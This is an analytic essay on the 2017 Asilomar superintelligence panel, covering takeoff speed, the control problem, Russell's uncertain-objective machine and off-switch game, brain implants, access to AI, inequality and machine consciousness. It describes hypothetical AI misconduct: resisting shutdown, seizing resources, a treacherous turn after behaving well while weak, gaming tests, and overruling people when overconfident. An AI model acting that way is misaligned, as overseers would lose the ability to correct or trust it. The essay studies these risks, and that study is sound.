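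That estimate left out skill at choosing experiments, which, according to Jaffe and Sherburn, makes computing power for experiments about 16% more productive per point. If AI runs the whole laboratory, including this skill in the estimate makes progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still pays for people, progress is self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. A laboratory that automates most of its research could therefore see fast progress that becomes self-sustaining only when the laboratory automates the rest.

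Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the path to superintelligence. With the trend included, better research judgement alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over from one chip to enormous clusters, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

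There is less evidence that AI is good at choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the human benchmark, and their choices of what to cite only 26% as well. The agents were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. But agents score well on this test by proposing what people were about to do anyway, so an AI with better ideas than the whole profession would also get a low score. Having experts grade the ideas is also imperfect, because experts disagree. When Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals, it estimated that other researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

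Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will transform the economy. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of a company that aims to automate all work, who thought AGI was another three decades away. Matthew Barnett, who had worked with Erdil at the research group Epoch AI, expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected that to take 30 to 35 years or more. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret AI's uneven development. Erdil gave his interview before the acceleration that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, so he couldn't take it into account.

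### How Selman and Kurzweil have done

The uneven process Selman described fits 2026 well. AI matches or exceeds people at tasks whose answers are easy to check, from predicting how proteins fold to Olympiad mathematics. Progress is slower where someone has to test an idea in the physical world. As Hassabis argued in January 2026, experiments in biology, chemistry and physics can take months or years, and more computing power does little to speed them up. Even within AI research, the models' efficiency often differed by a factor of ten or more from one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems to the next.

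But Selman was too cautious about pace. He predicted that machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding" after ten years and would need twenty or thirty to build up a young adult's knowledge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018). Eight years later, few young adults know as much as AI does, though whether it understands anything is debatable.

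People now disagree about whether AI has reached human level, as Kurzweil predicted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI is already beginning to move past human level towards superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). When an interviewer put a similar remark of Altman's to Hassabis, he replied "absolutely not" and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term, CMSWire reports. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. In January 2026 he thought that might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he listed learning continuously and learning from a few examples among the missing abilities. At Asilomar he said that the speed of the move to superintelligence would depend on the architecture, and he doesn't think anyone has the final architecture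 yet, so the question remains open. Kurzweil also predicted that people will look back and agree AGI had been around for years, which can't be tested while they still disagree.

If Selman is right, the length of takeoff also depends partly on how human-level AI is defined. Suppose AI surpasses everyone at mathematics in 2026, at law in 2030 and at surgery in 2038, but only in 2045 becomes as good as an ordinary nurse at calming a frightened patient. If that is the last skill required, human-level AI arrives in 2045, when AI is already superhuman at virtually everything else. Takeoff would then take no time at all, though it would follow two decades of gradual change. Both Musk, who expected days, and those who expected years could claim to be right.

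The transition is better timed from when AI can do AI research without people, because people then no longer slow the feedback Good described. Suppose a laboratory reaches that point and keeps the same number of chips. If the computing power needed for a given result halves in eight months, then four, then two, the fast view is right. If the halvings take eight months, then twelve, then twenty, resistance outweighs the feedback and the slow view is right. No laboratory has published such a record. The nearest substitute is the quality of the best answers AI can reach on hard research problems, which would start doubling more quickly if AI were overcoming diminishing returns as well as saving time.

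## Whether a superintelligence could be controlled

A slow takeoff would give people time to correct their mistakes, but only if the machine didn't prevent it. In the published excerpts from the panel, no speaker claims to know how to guarantee this. Harris explained why a distant date for superintelligence shouldn't reassure anyone, Hassabis suggested spending years checking an AI before going further, and Kurzweil doubted that technology alone would be enough. Bostrom's quoted remarks concern the pace of AI more than its control, but he, Russell and Tallinn all gave talks at the same conference and had discussed control elsewhere.

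In principles reprinted by 33rd Square, participants in the wider conference agreed that highly autonomous systems should have goals that "can be assured to align with human values", and that any AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself should be under strict controls. They didn't specify how to achieve either.

Tegmark said in a 2018 TED talk that Tallinn likes to compare AI with a rocket, which needs steering as well as power. Tallinn told Edge, an online magazine, that he worked on risks from AI because he expected his effort to make more difference there than on inequality or global warming.

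Musk was the most pessimistic of the speakers. In November 2017 he told employees of Neuralink, his company for linking brains to computers, that efforts to make AI safe had "a 5 to 10 percent chance of success", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there's only a small chance* (2017). The article gives no calculation behind the figure, so it is useful more as a sign of his worry than as a forecast.

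### Harris on distant dates

Harris said on stage that people find it "totally consoling" to think superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. They are assuming, he said, "that you know how long it will take to build this safely", as Big Think quotes him. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Learning to build a superintelligence safely will take some number of years.
2. People will be ready only if they start at least that many years before somebody builds one.
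3. Nobody knows the number.
4. A distant date therefore doesn't show that there is time to spare.

Suppose superintelligence is 50 years away. If safety takes 20 years of work, people can wait 30 years to start and still be ready. If it takes 60, they are already ten years late. Now suppose the work is equally likely to take 10, 30, 60 or 90 years. Starting today gives a 50% chance of finishing in time. Starting in 25 years gives a 25% chance, because only the ten-year project would still fit.

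Russell made the same point in his talk at the conference by imagining an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066 and asking when exactly people should begin to worry. In his earlier slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, aliens send an e-mail saying they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Few governments would wait until year 29 to act on such a message. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who also spoke at Asilomar, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that people were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

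Harris's argument shows that superintelligence being far off is not, by itself, a good reason to ignore the problem. It supports starting work on safety, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Safety might take only five years to work out, and early work may be of little use, which is the doubt behind Etzioni's objection. If researchers can only learn what they need from systems close to superintelligence, the first 40 of the 50 years may achieve little.

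Harris has since stopped talking about distant dates. In an earlier TED talk, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, he said fifty years "is not that much time" for such a challenge. In a later episode of his podcast Making Sense, he said that the present generation has to walk the tightrope, "Not a hundred years from now". Anyone who agrees with Hassabis that human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 cannot count on having decades to make it safe, and so has to ask how hard that will be.

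### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

In his book, Bostrom gives a reason to think that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard. He first argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, because being good at planning doesn't make an agent kind. He then argues that almost any goal would give the machine reasons to keep running and to acquire resources, since both would help it achieve that goal.

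A superintelligence whose only goal was to make a country's trains run on time would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because some trains would then be late. It would also have reasons to acquire more computers, to improve its timetables, and to divert electricity from hospitals, to protect the railway from power cuts. It would not need to fear death or hate patients to do any of this. Russell made this argument in the slides of his conference talk with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

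In an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, Russell expects trouble to come from people giving machines the wrong objectives, perhaps by accident. King Midas made this kind of mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell calls the spontaneously evil machines of fiction vanishingly unlikely.

Limiting a machine to small tasks, an obvious precaution, is harder than it sounds because the machine can always find more to do, even on a small task. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sat on the technical panel that followed the nine speakers, explained the problem in a 2017 MIRI talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example was a machine that has to fill a cauldron and scores 1 if it is full and 0 if it isn't. Once the cauldron looks full, the machine still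 can't be certain, because there may be a leak or a faulty sensor. Pouring in more water might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so it keeps pouring.

Bostrom's argument explains what a machine has an incentive to do, but not how strong that incentive is. Seizing a power station might raise the railway machine's chance of success by 1%, but carry a 20% risk that people notice and shut it down. The machine would then do better to leave the station alone. That changes if it becomes so capable that nobody would notice the seizure. We should therefore expect a weak AI to behave well whether or not its goals are safe, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about a strong AI. Slate Star Codex reports that attendees worried about such a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people have given it enough power.

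None of this requires a fast takeoff. When the writer Martin Ford asked about an AI that improves itself in a runaway loop, Bostrom called that "one scenario and one problem" among several. He had been more dramatic in his book, comparing people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", a line quoted in the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016).

His talk just before the panel, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017), was more practical. In the slides, he set developers the task of solving "scalable control", meaning control that keeps working as an AI becomes more capable. He listed eleven lines of technical research, including ways to make AI accept correction, to see how it reaches its decisions and to detect when its circumstances have changed. He also raised the possibility that safety would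 need significant extra work after the AI was finished, or would make it perform worse at first. A developer racing against others would be tempted to skip the extra work or reject safety measures that worsened performance.

Simpler remedies have met objections. Some people would just switch the machine off, to which Russell replied, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". Others would keep it in a sealed computer. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's later book *Human Compatible* points out that if thousands of AIs drive cars and run social media, keeping them all in boxes is about as realistic as keeping electricity in a box.

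### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell presented his own remedy on Friday 6 January, the day before the panel. AI designers usually write down an objective and have the machine pursue it as well as it can. In his slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), he instead proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human values. The machine starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them mainly from how people behave.

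Researchers call this kind of learning inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a goal and the machine works out how to behave, whereas here the machine infers the goal by watching behaviour. If a woman walks past two cafés every morning to buy coffee at a third, she probably prefers the third. Russell and several colleagues turned this into a game between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't but is trying to give it to her. In the best solutions, the robot has a reason to ask questions before it acts, and the person has a reason to teach it.

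Russell's machine treats an instruction as evidence of what the person wants. If its owner tells it to make paperclips, it will probably conclude that she wants a metal rod bent into clips. If it sees some small chance that she wants the whole planet turned into paperclips, it will ask before doing anything drastic. A machine that simply maximises the number of times its owner says "thank you" might eventually threaten her until she says it all day. Russell's machine values thanks only as evidence that it has helped, which forced thanks would not provide.

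The off-switch is the best test of the idea. Suppose a household AI is considering a non-refundable holiday for its owner, Anna. It puts the chance that she would love the trip at 60%, which would be worth 10 to her, and the chance that she would hate it at 40%, which would be worth −10. The AI has three choices:

- Book at once. The average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.
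- Tell Anna the plan and let her use the off-switch. If she would love the trip, she lets the AI go ahead. If she would hate it, she switches the AI off and nothing happens. The average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

An AI that cares only about what Anna wants should therefore leave the switch alone. The advantage of 4 over booking at once comes entirely from her preventing bad holidays. An AI with the fixed goal of booking holidays would gain nothing from being switched off, so it would have a reason to disable the switch.

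The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If *U* is what the plan is worth to Anna, and she always knows whether it is good or bad for her, then

value of letting Anna decide = average of max(*U*, 0)

where max(*U*, 0) means *U* when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average can't be worse than the average from booking at once or from switching off. The options tie only when the AI is already certain whether the plan is good.

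### When Anna is wrong or the machine is sure

People make mistakes, and machines learn. Suppose Anna sometimes misjudges a plan and rejects good holidays as often as she accepts bad ones. The table gives the average result for different levels of error and confidence.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Anna's error rate | Book at once | Let Anna decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
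| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI does better by letting Anna decide as long as it is more likely to be wrong than she is. If her decisions are no better than chance, or if the AI becomes almost certain that it is right, it has a reason to go ahead without her.

An AI is sometimes right to overrule people. A self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed the off-switch. If the AI really is right 99% of the time and Anna 95%, she gets better holidays by letting it choose. People's mistakes also follow patterns that a machine can learn. *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) gives the example of Lee Sedol, who made moves that lost a game of Go to AlphaGo. Lee obviously didn't want to lose, so a machine that studies his moves has to allow for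 the limits of human thought. That is a lot to ask of a machine when people are, as Russell's conference slides put it, "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", among other things. In 2020, Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* still listed people who don't act rationally as further work.

Unjustified confidence is more dangerous. Suppose the AI is 99% sure of its plans but only 60% of them are good. It books at once and averages 2, whereas letting Anna decide would have averaged 5.5, even with her 5% error rate. The AI can't discover this from its own calculation, in which asking her looks like a waste.

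*Human Compatible* gives an example of how this could happen. A robot gets excellent evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents each, but she values them at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. The robot will never learn this, however much evidence it gets, if it hasn't considered that the day might matter. If it considers every possibility, it learns only what she wants at 12:08 on one particular morning in her bedroom. Russell admitted that no working AI could handle this kind of problem, though he thought current ideas about machine learning broadly covered it.

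One reply is to make the machine consult people whenever a mistake could be terrible. Suppose the AI is 99% sure of a plan that would be worth 10 if good, but −1,000 if bad. Going ahead is worth −0.1 on average, while asking a person who errs 5% of the time is worth about 8.9. So high stakes can justify asking even when the machine is much surer than the person. But the machine would ask only if it recognised that the stakes were high, which requires it to know a good deal about human values already, such as that people are fond of their cats.

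Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI and one of Russell's critics, objects that the machine lets people switch it off only because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, or can learn it some other way, it learns nothing new when they use the switch. Supporters can answer that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. But people want an off-switch for the case in which the machine has learned the wrong thing and is sure of it.

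Russell's mathematics is sound, and he is open in his slides about its limits. He lists a "desired theorem", that people are provably better off with the robot, and a plan to move the theory gradually towards reality. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical people at Asilomar thought uncertainty about rewards was feasible but would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. AI companies have since mostly taken a different approach, training a model to imitate human writing and then training it further to behave well.

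### Making it safe along the way

Hassabis said that the most capable developers might agree on safety procedures, or agree to verify their systems even if that took three years, according to the Trustless Computing Association's rough extracts. Kurzweil expected safety work to proceed one application at a time. He said that each application raises its own ethical issues, and gave self-driving cars as an example.

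Selman offers no remedy in the excerpts, but the uneven progress he predicted would help people keep control. If AI surpasses people at mathematics years before it can run a company or persuade a crowd, people will encounter superhuman ability in one field while they can still supervise AI in the others. Before anyone has to check an AI's plan for the whole economy, people could learn to check proofs they couldn't have written.

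Russell also had reasons for hope. Books, films and news reports contain an enormous amount of evidence about what people do and what other people think of it. Companies also need well-aligned machines long before superintelligence. One of Russell's slides shows an invented headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family cat for dinner, and a single incident like that could ruin the market for household robots. He proposed practical work on personal assistants, smart homes and simulations in which disasters could happen without hurting anyone.

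Kurzweil argued, less convincingly, that the problem is a familiar one. He said on stage that human-level AI "is by definition at human levels, therefore is human", so making AI ethical is the same task as making people ethical. But a machine can match people's work without sharing their motives, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without caring about the prize money. Even if Kurzweil were right, history gives little reason to trust a human being with the powers of a superintelligence.

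Learning from accidents works well when people are left to apply the lessons. Aviation became very safe partly because investigators found the faults in crashed airliners and had them fixed in the rest of the fleet. The method also requires small failures to resemble big ones. If Bostrom is right that an AI has reasons to behave while it is weak and reasons to stop once it is strong, the most important fault may not appear until the AI is strong.

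### What tests on present systems can show

Developers can test how an AI behaves before they release it, but a good score can be misleading. A model trained on cases from the test could do well on those cases without behaving as well on others.

Even if a model legitimately passes 1,000 tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would allow 3,000 failures a day in a million conversations. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which nobody can promise for a machine that will do things no one has done before.

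Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, would be the most direct defence against a treacherous turn. In 2017 people at Asilomar worried that nobody could work out an AI's reasons from the millions of numbers inside it. According to Slate Star Codex, the problem gets worse as AIs get larger, though several teams already seemed to be working on it.

If a method for controlling AI can't keep a current model honest about a spreadsheet, there is little reason to rely on it for a superintelligence. Success with current models is weaker evidence than failure, because people can still check most of what these models do and shut them down, and the method may depend on those conditions. If an AI becomes better than its examiners at everything, they may no longer be able to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one.

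Future systems may also learn differently. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is hard, argues that today's language models are helpful and honest largely because they learn by imitating people. It predicts that later AI will learn mainly by pursuing rewards that programmers define in code, and will treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. If that is right, experiments on present models reveal little about superintelligence. But this difference also weakens predictions of disaster, since a failure in a 2026 model needn't recur in a system with a different design, and a more capable AI might better understand what people mean. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that once AGI arrives, "we would be in uncharted territory".

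Even if a superintelligence could be controlled, it would matter who controlled it. At Asilomar, Kurzweil asked the audience to imagine that technologists had built the safest AI possible but had let the political system become totalitarian. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. An AI that fully obeyed its owner could, for example, help that owner create a plague. Nielsen adds that even well-meant alignment research can speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, perhaps because companies can sell obedient AI more easily.

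## What would make a future with superintelligence good

The panel's second question was what the speakers would like to happen. Harris hoped that more intelligence would solve problems that people have not yet been able to solve. According to Big Think, he argued that if AI could rid the world of diseases such as cancer, then people are already suffering from a lack of intelligence.

A superintelligence could find better drugs for tuberculosis and cheaper ways to deliver them, but somebody would still have to decide that poor patients should get them. Doctors have been able to cure the disease with antibiotics since about 1950, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries where many patients never get a diagnosis or can't finish the treatment.

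Musk said that if the only alternative to superintelligence was the end of civilization, people should start by deciding what kind of world with superintelligence they would like to live in. He thought a good one would require a much faster connection between people's brains and their computers, and access to AI for everyone.

### Musk's third layer

Musk described the brain as having two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, is involved in emotion and memory. The cortex, the folded outer layer, does most of the planning and reasoning. Roughly speaking, the limbic system produces a desire for cake, and the cortex plans the trip to the bakery. Musk said the two work well together because they have a good connection.

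Musk thought phones and computers already make up a third layer. He said that "everyone is already superhuman, and a cyborg", and that anyone with an internet link has more power than the President of the United States had 30 years earlier. That is true of looking up facts and reaching millions of readers, but not of commanding an army. He said the connection to this "digital tertiary layer" is weak, particularly for output. A person can read a page in two minutes but may need ten to type one. Musk wanted a direct link to the cortex to replace fingers, which he called "meat sticks".

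Musk hoped that AI connected in this way would be "tied to our consciousness, tied to our will", Big Think reports. Axios' *Elon Musk*, based on a 2018 interview, describes the fear behind this hope. Musk pointed out that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into small habitats, and he thought machines might do the same to people.

Kurzweil has long predicted something similar. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects people to merge with their machines through microscopic robots in the brain that connect it to outside computers. Both men therefore hope that people will keep up with superintelligence by becoming part of it.

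A few months after the panel, Musk unveiled Neuralink to build such a link, with $100 million in backing, according to Metz. In 2018 Musk told Axios he thought the company could achieve its goal in "on the order of a decade".

### How much a faster link would help

Engineers measure the speed of a connection in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails, and ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

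Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. Someone who types 120 words a minute, for example, presses about ten keys a second. Each letter carries only about one bit on average because English is predictable. After "Thursda", a reader can easily guess the next letter. The typist therefore conveys about 10 bits per second, or about 3 at a more ordinary 40 words a minute. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that this measure counts only what changes the result, so hitting a key harder adds nothing.

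The larger number comes from the eye. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* calculates it as 1.6 billion bits per second, based on about six million light-sensitive cone cells in one eye that each put out about 270 bits per second. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye send only about 10 million bits per second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), so the eye discards more than 99% of the information before the brain receives any. By either measure, people take in far more information than they express.

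If deliberate thought is as slow as typing, a faster brain-computer link will have little extra to transmit. Scientific American concludes that Musk "would probably be disappointed" by his own interface. Zheng and Meister call the false feeling that the mind can pursue endless thoughts at once "the Musk illusion." They also suggest, half in jest, that someone typing through an advanced Neuralink implant might communicate about as fast as on the telephone. That would still be an improvement on typing for most people, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts speech at about 35 bits per second. But anyone who can speak can get the same improvement from dictation software, without brain surgery.

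The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the figure of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain is slow, but it doesn't help Musk much. He wants people to share their plans and wishes with an AI, and information about muscle control would add little to that. Jiang also allows that people may have an inner stream of ideas faster than they can speak or type, and calls its size an open question.

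Jiang gives reasons to doubt that this stream is thousands of times faster. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and relies on trained movements and touch for the rest. An implant could speed up the turning, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up the decisions. Brain rhythms also seem to be tied to the speed of the body. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, yet their main electrical rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals.

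A faster brain implant could send messages that reflect a person's will less closely. Suppose a man thinks of a rude reply to his boss and decides against it. An implant that reads his brain well enough may detect both the rude reply and a politer one. If the implant waits for him to choose, he can communicate only as fast as he decides. If it doesn't wait, it may send words he had rejected. Jiang therefore expects that, as implants improve, how fast people can confirm what they mean will increasingly limit how fast they can communicate.

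Neuralink's results so far are consistent with this. In January 2024 the company implanted its device, which has 1,024 electrodes, in a person for the first time. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders and learned to move a computer cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink reported that he reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on targets, while its own engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By January 2026 the company reported 21 people in its trials. For someone who can't use his hands, nearly matching a mouse is a great benefit. But it restores an ability most people already have, and is far from the symbiosis Musk hoped for.

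Even a very successful implant would leave people communicating far more slowly than computers. If it let someone express 1,000 bits per second, that would be a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure, but two computers on a good home internet connection can exchange 100 million. People could never keep up with a superintelligence by talking faster, but they may not need to. The captain of a ship gives a few short orders an hour and still decides where it goes, because she understands the choices and the crew obeys. Ten bits per second would be plenty for steering a superintelligence if people understood the choices and the machine obeyed. Ensuring both is the control problem, which a faster connection doesn't solve.

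### Access for everyone

Musk based his second condition on a fear of tyranny. He warned that if only a small group had AI's powers, its members could become "dictators". He supported this with a quotation from Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century English historian, which he gave as "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". He said that if anyone who wanted AI could have it, the world would probably be more egalitarian than it was in 2017.

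His fear has a good historical basis, because dictators have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to shoot and clerks to collect taxes, and when enough of them refuse, the regime falls. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might need none of them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees to watch some 16 million people, and still missed a great deal. A superintelligence could read every message in the country and never defect.

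But wide access also helps people who want to do harm. If a billion people have a superintelligence and only one in a million would use it for mass murder, a thousand people will try it. Today such people mostly lack skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, which could have killed far more. A superintelligent adviser could have told its members what they were doing wrong. Musk himself described a danger of this kind to Axios, saying that anyone could already build a swarm of assassin drones very cheaply from a phone's face-recognition chip, a standard drone and a small explosive.

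Defenders would have AI too, and in some fields that may be enough. If criminals use AI to write convincing e-mails, banks can use it to spot the fraud. Epidemics are harder to defend against, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to billions of people. Whether wide access is safe therefore depends on how easy defence is compared with attack, which may differ for each weapon.

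Bostrom had examined a related problem, what AI developers should share, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that it made a small group less likely to keep AI's benefits for itself. In the longer term, he thought sharing safety techniques and goals looked good, but sharing source code and scientific results might make the race so close that the leading developer would lose if it took any safety measure that caused a delay. So even if every user were harmless, Bostrom would have had a reason to worry about giving everyone the means to build a superintelligence.

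He seems to have said something similar on stage. In the Trustless Computing Association's rough extracts, he suggests that the advantages of being first might be a reason to create a society where AI is "restricted and unified", which is nearly the opposite of what Musk wanted.

One compromise is to let everyone use AI without letting everyone own a copy. A company can run the system on its own computers, help a farmer plan irrigation and refuse to help a terrorist cause a plague. This addresses much of the objection about weapons but not Musk's objection, because the company that decides what to refuse then holds the concentrated power that he and Acton feared. The compromise is acceptable only if courts, voters or rivals can restrain that company.

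### The question about winners

An audience member, apparently Brynjolfsson, asked about leaders pulling further ahead through what he called winner-take-all effects, and about what mechanisms could spread prosperity widely. He recalled that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had said at the conference the day before that people care about relative as well as absolute income.

AI could easily produce extreme inequality. The company with the best system attracts the most customers and can spend their payments on chips that improve the system further. Customers may gain from this too, so wide access and extreme inequality can exist together. Suppose AI doubles a nurse's income and multiplies the income of the company's owner by a thousand. The nurse can buy twice as much of anything that factories can make more of, but the owner can now outbid her for whatever is scarce, such as a house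 by the sea or a politician's attention. The owner can also pay to run a million copies of an AI when the nurse can afford one, so equal permission to use AI would not create Musk's "even playing field".

No published account gives a named speaker's reply to the question. In the Trustless Computing Association's extracts, the question is followed by an unattributed call for regulators, and Big Think's account shows that the call was Musk's. Musk cited Lord Acton about 15 minutes after he first set out his two conditions, so the remark may have prompted the question or answered it.

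According to Slate Star Codex, most economists at the conference thought technology was already putting people out of work, and one used horses to explain the danger. The number of horses grew after the stirrup made them more useful, and grew again after the railway took over their long journeys, but it fell after the car. AI may make people more productive for a time, as the stirrup did for horses, and later replace them. Many at the conference were optimistic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to write software, but that is now one of the things AI does best.

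If people's work loses its value, they will need some other claim on what the machines produce, such as public payments or a share in ownership. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that everyone should get some of the gains from superintelligence because its development exposes everyone to its risks. Similarly, under the conference's own principles, the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly", and superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization" (as reprinted by 33rd Square). The principles don't specify who would collect the money or make the owners pay.

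Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, points out in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that a policy rarely benefits everybody, and that an instruction to help as many people as possible could justify badly hurting a few. A rule about sharing therefore needs rights alongside it, so that a large total gain isn't enough to justify, for example, flooding a village to power a data centre.

These are political problems, like Kurzweil's case of a safe AI under a totalitarian government. Lin remembered Harris making a similar point on stage, that people could misuse even a perfect AI given to them by God. Hassabis thought nobody had given enough attention to how many AIs there should be and who would set their goals. Musk's two conditions leave both questions open. For example, if two neighbours with brain implants have opposite wishes, the implants don't settle whose AI should give way.

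### Chalmers and the empty world

Chalmers raised the possibility that very intelligent machines will not be conscious, although people usually assume they will be. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Big Think's *Automation Nightmare* quotes Chalmers describing a "massive failure mode" in which superhuman AIs populate the whole world and none of them is conscious. He called that "a 0 outcome, and among the worst possible outcomes".

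The argument has three steps:

1. Nothing has value or meaning unless somebody experiences something.
2. A machine can be superintelligent without experiencing anything.
3. If such machines replaced every conscious being, nothing of value would remain.

The second step is plausible because, according to Commonweal, Chalmers, like Bostrom, judges intelligence by what a system can do. A machine could compose a symphony and play it perfectly without consciously hearing it, and if its audience were similar machines, no one would benefit from the concert.

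The first step is more controversial, though Chalmers claimed only that many people with different views accept it. The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected it. In 1903 he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and he thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Someone who agrees with Moore could find some value in a galaxy full of unconscious mathematicians, since their theorems would still be true and perhaps elegant, though few people would give up everyone they love for it.

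Calling the outcome zero also means that it isn't the worst imaginable, since a world full of misery would be below zero. An empty world hurts nobody, but it is terrible compared with what might have existed instead. Chalmers's problem arises only if people and animals are gone. It doesn't arise if unconscious machines do the work while conscious people enjoy the results.

Chalmers suggested that, as a precaution, there may be "an imperative to create human-like AGI". Nobody has a complete theory of consciousness, and people know their own case best, so they could be most confident that a human-like machine was conscious. The proposal depends on what "human-like" means. A chatbot trained on human writing talks like a person, but its inner workings are very different from a brain's. If consciousness depends on those inner workings, talking like a person is only weak evidence of it. Copying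 the brain more closely would give stronger evidence, but would probably be a slower way to build a useful machine.

An expert comment in Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* also gives two strong reasons not to make machines conscious. Conscious machines would have interests of their own, which would make them harder to align with human interests. They might also suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers and in ways nobody would recognise. A company can copy a program a million times in an afternoon, so a single mistake about what hurts it could cause more pain than any human institution has. Chalmers's remedy for a future with no value therefore risks creating one with negative value.

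Refusing to build conscious machines may not prevent them. Nautilus' *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* warns that consciousness could arise as a side effect of a feature that companies add for another reason, and that without a tested theory nobody could be sure whether it had arisen. Without such a theory, nobody could confirm that Chalmers's human-like machines were conscious either.

The safer way to avoid an empty world is to keep conscious people living in it. Musk's and Kurzweil's plans keep people inside the system, but may not keep them conscious. If devices gradually replace a woman's brain cells, she will eventually be mostly machine. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that she would probably stay conscious if each device did exactly what the old cells did. If he is wrong, she would stop feeling anything, and her friends couldn't tell because she would still say she felt fine.

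## Whether developers could slow down

A developer who takes time to check an AI before using it may fall behind one who doesn't. The panel therefore spent part of its hour on how to slow development down. In the Trustless Computing Association's rough extracts, Hassabis wanted the leading developers to reach an agreement, Bostrom wanted one developer to be far enough ahead to slow down alone, and Musk expected governments to step in.

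When someone asked Hassabis for a core challenge to tackle now, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish", in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to what their AI can do and may hold it back. He expected such a race to be hard to prevent worldwide, especially between national governments. His suggestion that developers might spend three years verifying their systems would work only if every serious competitor waited too.

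Bostrom thought the overall speed of AI progress would be hard to change because big forces were driving it. He saw more promise in making sure that whoever reached superintelligence first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition.

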